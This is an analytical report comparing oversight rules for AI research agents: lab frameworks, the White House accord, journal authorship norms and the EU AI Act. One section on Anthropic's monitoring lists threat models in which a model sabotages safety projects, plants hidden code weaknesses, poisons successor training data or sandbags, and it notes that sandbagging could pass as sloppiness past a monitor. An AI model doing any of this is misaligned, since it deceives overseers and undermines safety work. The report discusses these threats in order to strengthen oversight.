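The largest AI companies publish safety frameworks that define worrying levels of capability. One such capability is AI research, because a model that speeds up the development of its successors could make other risks arrive sooner. Anthropic sets its threshold at twice the rate of progress before AI assistance. According to the LessWrong post *AI hallucinating misleading information*, Anthropic concluded in its August 2026 risk report that its models had not reached this threshold, although their capabilities were growing faster than linearly.

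Other companies have used similar thresholds. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set the "High" level at a model that would help every OpenAI researcher as much as a very capable mid-career research engineer would. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework included a level at which AI development speeds up substantially, for example to twice the rate of 2020–2024.

These thresholds concern what a model can do and don't specify how closely anyone should read its experiments. Suppose agents let a company run 38 studies a week instead of 20, and progress rises in proportion. Progress would still not have doubled, but reviewers working the same hours would have only about half as much time for each study.

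In June 2026, Anthropic reported that its engineers shipped eight times as much code per quarter, on average, as they did from 2021 to 2025. By May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. With eight times as much code to review, an engineer who used to spend a tenth of the week on review would need four-fifths of it to give every line the same attention, and one who used to spend a fifth would need more than a week. GRC Report's *Anthropic's Latest Findings Point to a Growing Governance Challenge Inside AI Development* describes review as the new bottleneck.

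### Monitoring and outside review at Anthropic

Anthropic does monitor the work of its own agents. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report covers monitoring of Claude Code and of pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code. It assesses several ways in which a model could cause harm from inside the company. The model might sabotage a particular safety project, insert hidden weaknesses into code, poison the training data of later models, or sandbag across many safety projects. (Sandbagging is deliberately doing worse work than one is capable of.)

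These are all deliberate acts, whereas the methodological failures in AutoResearchEval mostly look like poor work. A monitor that searches for signs of bad intent could easily pass an honest experiment with the wrong control. But widespread sandbagging might look a lot like ordinary sloppiness, with a weak baseline in one study and a missing control in another. A review deep enough to find methodological failures would therefore help against both sandbagging and honest mistakes, without reviewers having to work out what the model intended.

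The independence of the checks also matters. One of Anthropic's system cards, the documents that accompany new models, includes Claude's review of the company's alignment assessment. Such a review might turn up useful objections, but it can't replace one by an outsider.

Anthropic has also used outside reviewers. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of the part of the February report on risks from automated research and development. METR had access to some non-public material and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. One problem was a survey about use of the model, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk. It cited the sample size, the wording and framing of the questions, and earlier research in which people struggled to give calibrated answers to similar questions.

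This was a good example of deep, independent review. METR examined how the evidence supported the claim and found a weakness that someone reading only the conclusion would miss. It also published separate reviews of the original text and the expected revision, so readers can see what changed. But METR was reviewing the company's argument about risk, not the studies that agents carry out every day.

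An outside review is also not automatic. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep Anthropic to its public mission, could have requested one for the August report but had not.

### The White House accord

Outside auditors will soon be more common. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers companies that train and deploy frontier models. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks. The company sets up controls on its models, an internal team checks that they work, an outside auditor or evaluator checks them again, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure somebody fixes the problems.

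The accord set no dates, but the White House published some in December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timeline for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they aim to have held a meeting of the board committee. The commitments are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors' work.

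The accord's controls cover capabilities, alignment, dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, and models that access computer systems in unintended ways. They do not require anyone to check whether an agent's research conclusions are sound, so a company could meet every deadline without changing how it reviews its agents' studies.

The accord could still affect research review indirectly. If an agent designs and runs the test used to show that a safety control works, the control's auditor has to decide whether to trust that test. A careful auditor would ask for the trace and code. If the auditor accepts the agent's report instead, a flaw in the test's method could go unnoticed at all four layers, because the internal team and the board committee might rely on the same test.

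### Publication rules

Journals had to respond quickly when researchers began listing ChatGPT as an author in the winter of 2022–23. *The ethics of using artificial intelligence in scientific research* reports that some ethicists thought an AI system could be an author if it contributed enough, while others wanted no AI used in preparing manuscripts. In 2023, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, which has more than 4,500 member journals, took a middle position and told journals to require authors to disclose AI assistance.

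Newer rules mention agents. *AI and authorship*, a set of publication norms from September 2026, requires authors to disclose any generative AI, including "analytic agents", that they use in the research or writing. They must state the tool's name, version and provider, when they used it and for which tasks. They remain solely accountable for the paper and must verify its data, code, statistical claims and conclusions.

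Machine-learning conferences have similar rules. ICLR, one of the largest, required authors at its 2026 conference to disclose any use of a language model and held them responsible for everything they submitted.

These duties do not depend on how autonomous the AI is. An author who uses AI to translate two paragraphs and an author whose agent ran the whole study both have to disclose the tool and verify the result. The second author has far more to verify, but the rule does not specify how to do it or how to show that it was done. An author might consider a careful reading of the final draft to be enough, though it would not have revealed that the agent in the fly study used only one fly.

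Editors can't easily check either, because they receive a statement about the tool and often no trace. The AI auditor that Luo and colleagues tested was hardly better than chance when it had only the paper. Requiring authors to submit the trace, or at least the number of analyses the agent tried, would probably expose more methodological failures than requiring a longer disclosure statement.

Agents4Science, a 2025 conference at which AI systems were the main authors and reviewers, came closer to an autonomy profile. Its organisers required each paper to include a checklist that rated AI involvement separately for the hypothesis, experimental design, analysis and writing. The four grades ran from at least 95% human work to more than 95% AI work. This would distinguish a study in which a person chose the question from one in which the agent did. But greater AI involvement did not lead to stricter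 review, and the grades recorded AI's share of the work rather than how many decisions it made without a person looking.

### What scientists owe for their agents' work

In *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock (2026) go further than most journal policies. They argue that an agent cannot be an author because nobody can hold it morally responsible, so its human users must oversee it carefully, disclose what it contributed, and answer for the research after publication, including by correcting or retracting it.

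Resnik and colleagues recommend overseeing the agent like a graduate student or postdoctoral researcher who will make some mistakes and needs criticism. They also recommend involving people early and at important decision points, which fits the evidence that reviews before the main experiment and before release can catch different problems. But they rely on scientists making a deliberate effort to stay engaged, and the experiments on automation complacency suggest that effort alone often isn't enough.

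One objection is that this much supervision defeats the purpose of using an agent. Resnik and colleagues reply that greater efficiency should not mean less rigour or accountability, and that close oversight makes sense while the technology is so new. They accept that some work, such as molecular screening and carbon dating, might eventually become highly automated. They don't say what evidence would justify relaxing oversight, a question that audits and planted errors could help answer.

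Another objection is that a paper might have no eligible author. If an agent does a whole study and a scientist only makes a few small suggestions at the end, the agent can't be an author and the scientist hasn't contributed enough to be one. Resnik and colleagues would require people to contribute more from the start. If it is too late for that, a person could audit the data, propose another interpretation or reproduce part of the experiment. Authorship rules could therefore encourage review, because the scientist could earn authorship by auditing the agent's analysis.

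The duty to answer for the work could also have legal consequences. US federal rules allow a finding of research misconduct against someone who acted recklessly, even without intent to deceive. Resnik and colleagues think using AI to conduct research without reviewing the output would count as reckless. They acknowledge that a misconduct case over an agent's actions would be unprecedented and that institutions need guidance on how to distinguish recklessness from negligence. A scientist who skims a finished paper has technically reviewed the output, so the guidance would have to cover how thorough the review was as well as whether it happened.

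Resnik and colleagues also use a scale of autonomy, from Stage 0, where researchers use no AI, to Stage 3, where AI does its own research without substantial human control. They place current agents at Stage 2, partial autonomy under human supervision. The scale doesn't tie higher stages to more review. In effect, the three duties rule out Stage 3, since such a study would by definition lack the supervision that authors owe.

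### Different checks for different tasks

Working scientists seem to want more specific safeguards. The research institute Ai2 interviewed 17 people in the natural, applied and social sciences for its *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, published in November 2026. The institute identified five parts of trust in an agent: validation, privacy, objectivity, accountability and transparency, of which only validation is directly about whether the answer is right.

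The necessary checks depend on the task. For a literature review, Ai2 suggests testing whether the agent overlooked conflicting evidence or drew conclusions its sources don't support. For data analysis, a researcher needs to know which methods the agent used, which files it opened and whether someone can reproduce the result. In a laboratory, the agent has to respect limits on temperature and toxic materials. An agent could pass one of these checks and fail another, which again favours setting requirements task by task.

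Many participants welcomed help with large datasets, code, documentation and administration. They disagreed more about the future, with some excited about faster progress and others worried about what would be left for human scientists. One early-career biologist limited their own AI use while learning skills they hoped to teach. The interviews are better for identifying concerns than for measuring how common they are, because there were so few participants and they came from a network Ai2 had built through earlier surveys.

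### Whether science needs autonomous agents at all

All of these rules assume that people will use autonomous agents. Mohammad Hosseini, who co-wrote the paper on authors' duties, had questioned this assumption four months earlier in *Does science need autonomous AI?* (Hosseini, 2026). He considers three arguments for autonomous research tools and finds none of them convincing.

The first argument is that such tools will speed up discoveries that improve health. Hosseini replies that science improves health only when it is aligned with human values, which people disagree about and cannot easily translate into algorithms. The second is that the tools will lower costs, but Hosseini thinks many estimates leave out development, maintenance, environmental damage, human oversight and the work of redoing faulty studies. The third is that faster science will help with urgent problems such as climate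 change. Hosseini answers that the tools have a large environmental impact, produce a lot of poor output for people to sort through, and address a problem we already know enough to act on.

The point about the time spent checking and repairing an agent's work is the most useful here, because an organisation can test it by comparing those hours with the hours the agent saves. The point about climate change is weaker as a general argument because, even if policy is the main obstacle there, many other fields still lack knowledge, such as what causes most neurodegenerative diseases. Hosseini's case is also harder to make in mathematics, where proof checkers make verification easy.

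Hosseini would prefer "AI in the loop", where people do the science and AI verifies and strengthens it. Some evidence supports this. The best AI system in Litvak's test caught a much larger share of planted errors than the *BMJ*'s human reviewers did, though the papers and errors were different. But using AI to check human work doesn't rule out letting agents do some studies themselves, especially where a strong external check exists.

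### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use (European Commission, *Article 14*). This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and it must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". Developers can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the organisation that uses it, or do both.

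Article 14 requires that the people responsible be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Awareness is a modest requirement, because warnings and training have often failed to prevent the bias. The article is much more specific about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. With some exceptions, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

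For other systems, the Act does not define "commensurate". If one system recommends candidates for a job and another rejects them automatically, the second should have more oversight, but the Act doesn't specify whether a person should check every rejection or one in twenty. The *Human oversight guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, explains the oversight requirements paragraph by paragraph, but organisations will still have to choose how much oversight to use and defend that choice.

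The organisation that uses the system has duties as well. Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026), in *The EU AI Act*, explain that a hospital using a high-risk system must keep logs and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Breaking the rules on high-risk systems can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

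How regulators test compliance could matter as much as the wording of the law. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of tests, from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether the oversight works. A checklist might include whether a trained person can overrule the system. The British mammogram readers who used AI met that standard but still did worse when the AI missed a cancer. An experiment with known errors would reveal this problem, which a checklist would miss.

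The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force six days earlier postponed them. They will now apply to stand-alone systems, such as those for hiring, education and credit, from 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. They will apply to AI inside products already covered by safety rules, such as medical devices and machinery, from 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

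Even then, most research agents will probably fall outside Article 14. Article 2 of the Act exempts AI systems that developers build and put into service solely for scientific research and development, along with their output. It also exempts research on AI systems before they reach the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. The first exemption would cover an agent that a university builds to analyse fly videos.

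A general-purpose coding agent would not qualify for the EU AI Act's research exemption, because its developer sells it for many uses. But Article 14, which requires human oversight, covers only high-risk systems, and the Act does not list scientific research as a high-risk use. A scientist could therefore have such an agent reanalyse a health survey and publish the result without any duty under Article 14. That would change if the agent marked students' work or served as a safety component in regulated machinery.

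This leaves a gap between research and its applications. If a company turns the agent's finding about diabetes into software that diagnoses patients, the software may well be high-risk, and the law would then require oversight of it. But a mistake in the original study could already be part of the software's design. The FDA's rules on decision support have a similar limit, since they apply to the tool a clinician uses and not to every study behind it.

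### The rules compared

In the table, the duties that Resnik and colleagues describe are a proposal, and the White House commitments are voluntary.

| Rule | What triggers it | What review it demands | Does the demand rise with autonomy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's threshold for AI research | AI doubles the rate of progress | An assessment of the model's effect on progress, not of each study | No; it depends on the pace of research |
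| White House accord | A company trains or deploys frontier models | An internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee check the safety controls | No |
| *AI and authorship* | Authors use generative AI in the research or writing | Authors disclose the tool and verify the content | No, although authors have more to verify when they delegate more |
| Agents4Science checklist | Authors submit a paper to the conference | Authors grade AI involvement at four stages | No; only the recorded grade changes |
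| Resnik and colleagues | A scientist uses a research agent | People take part early and at important decisions, and answer for the result | Partly; agents need more care than other tools, but the amount is not graded |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Someone uses a high-risk system, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Competent people can understand, override and stop the system | Yes, but without set amounts, and most research agents are probably outside it |
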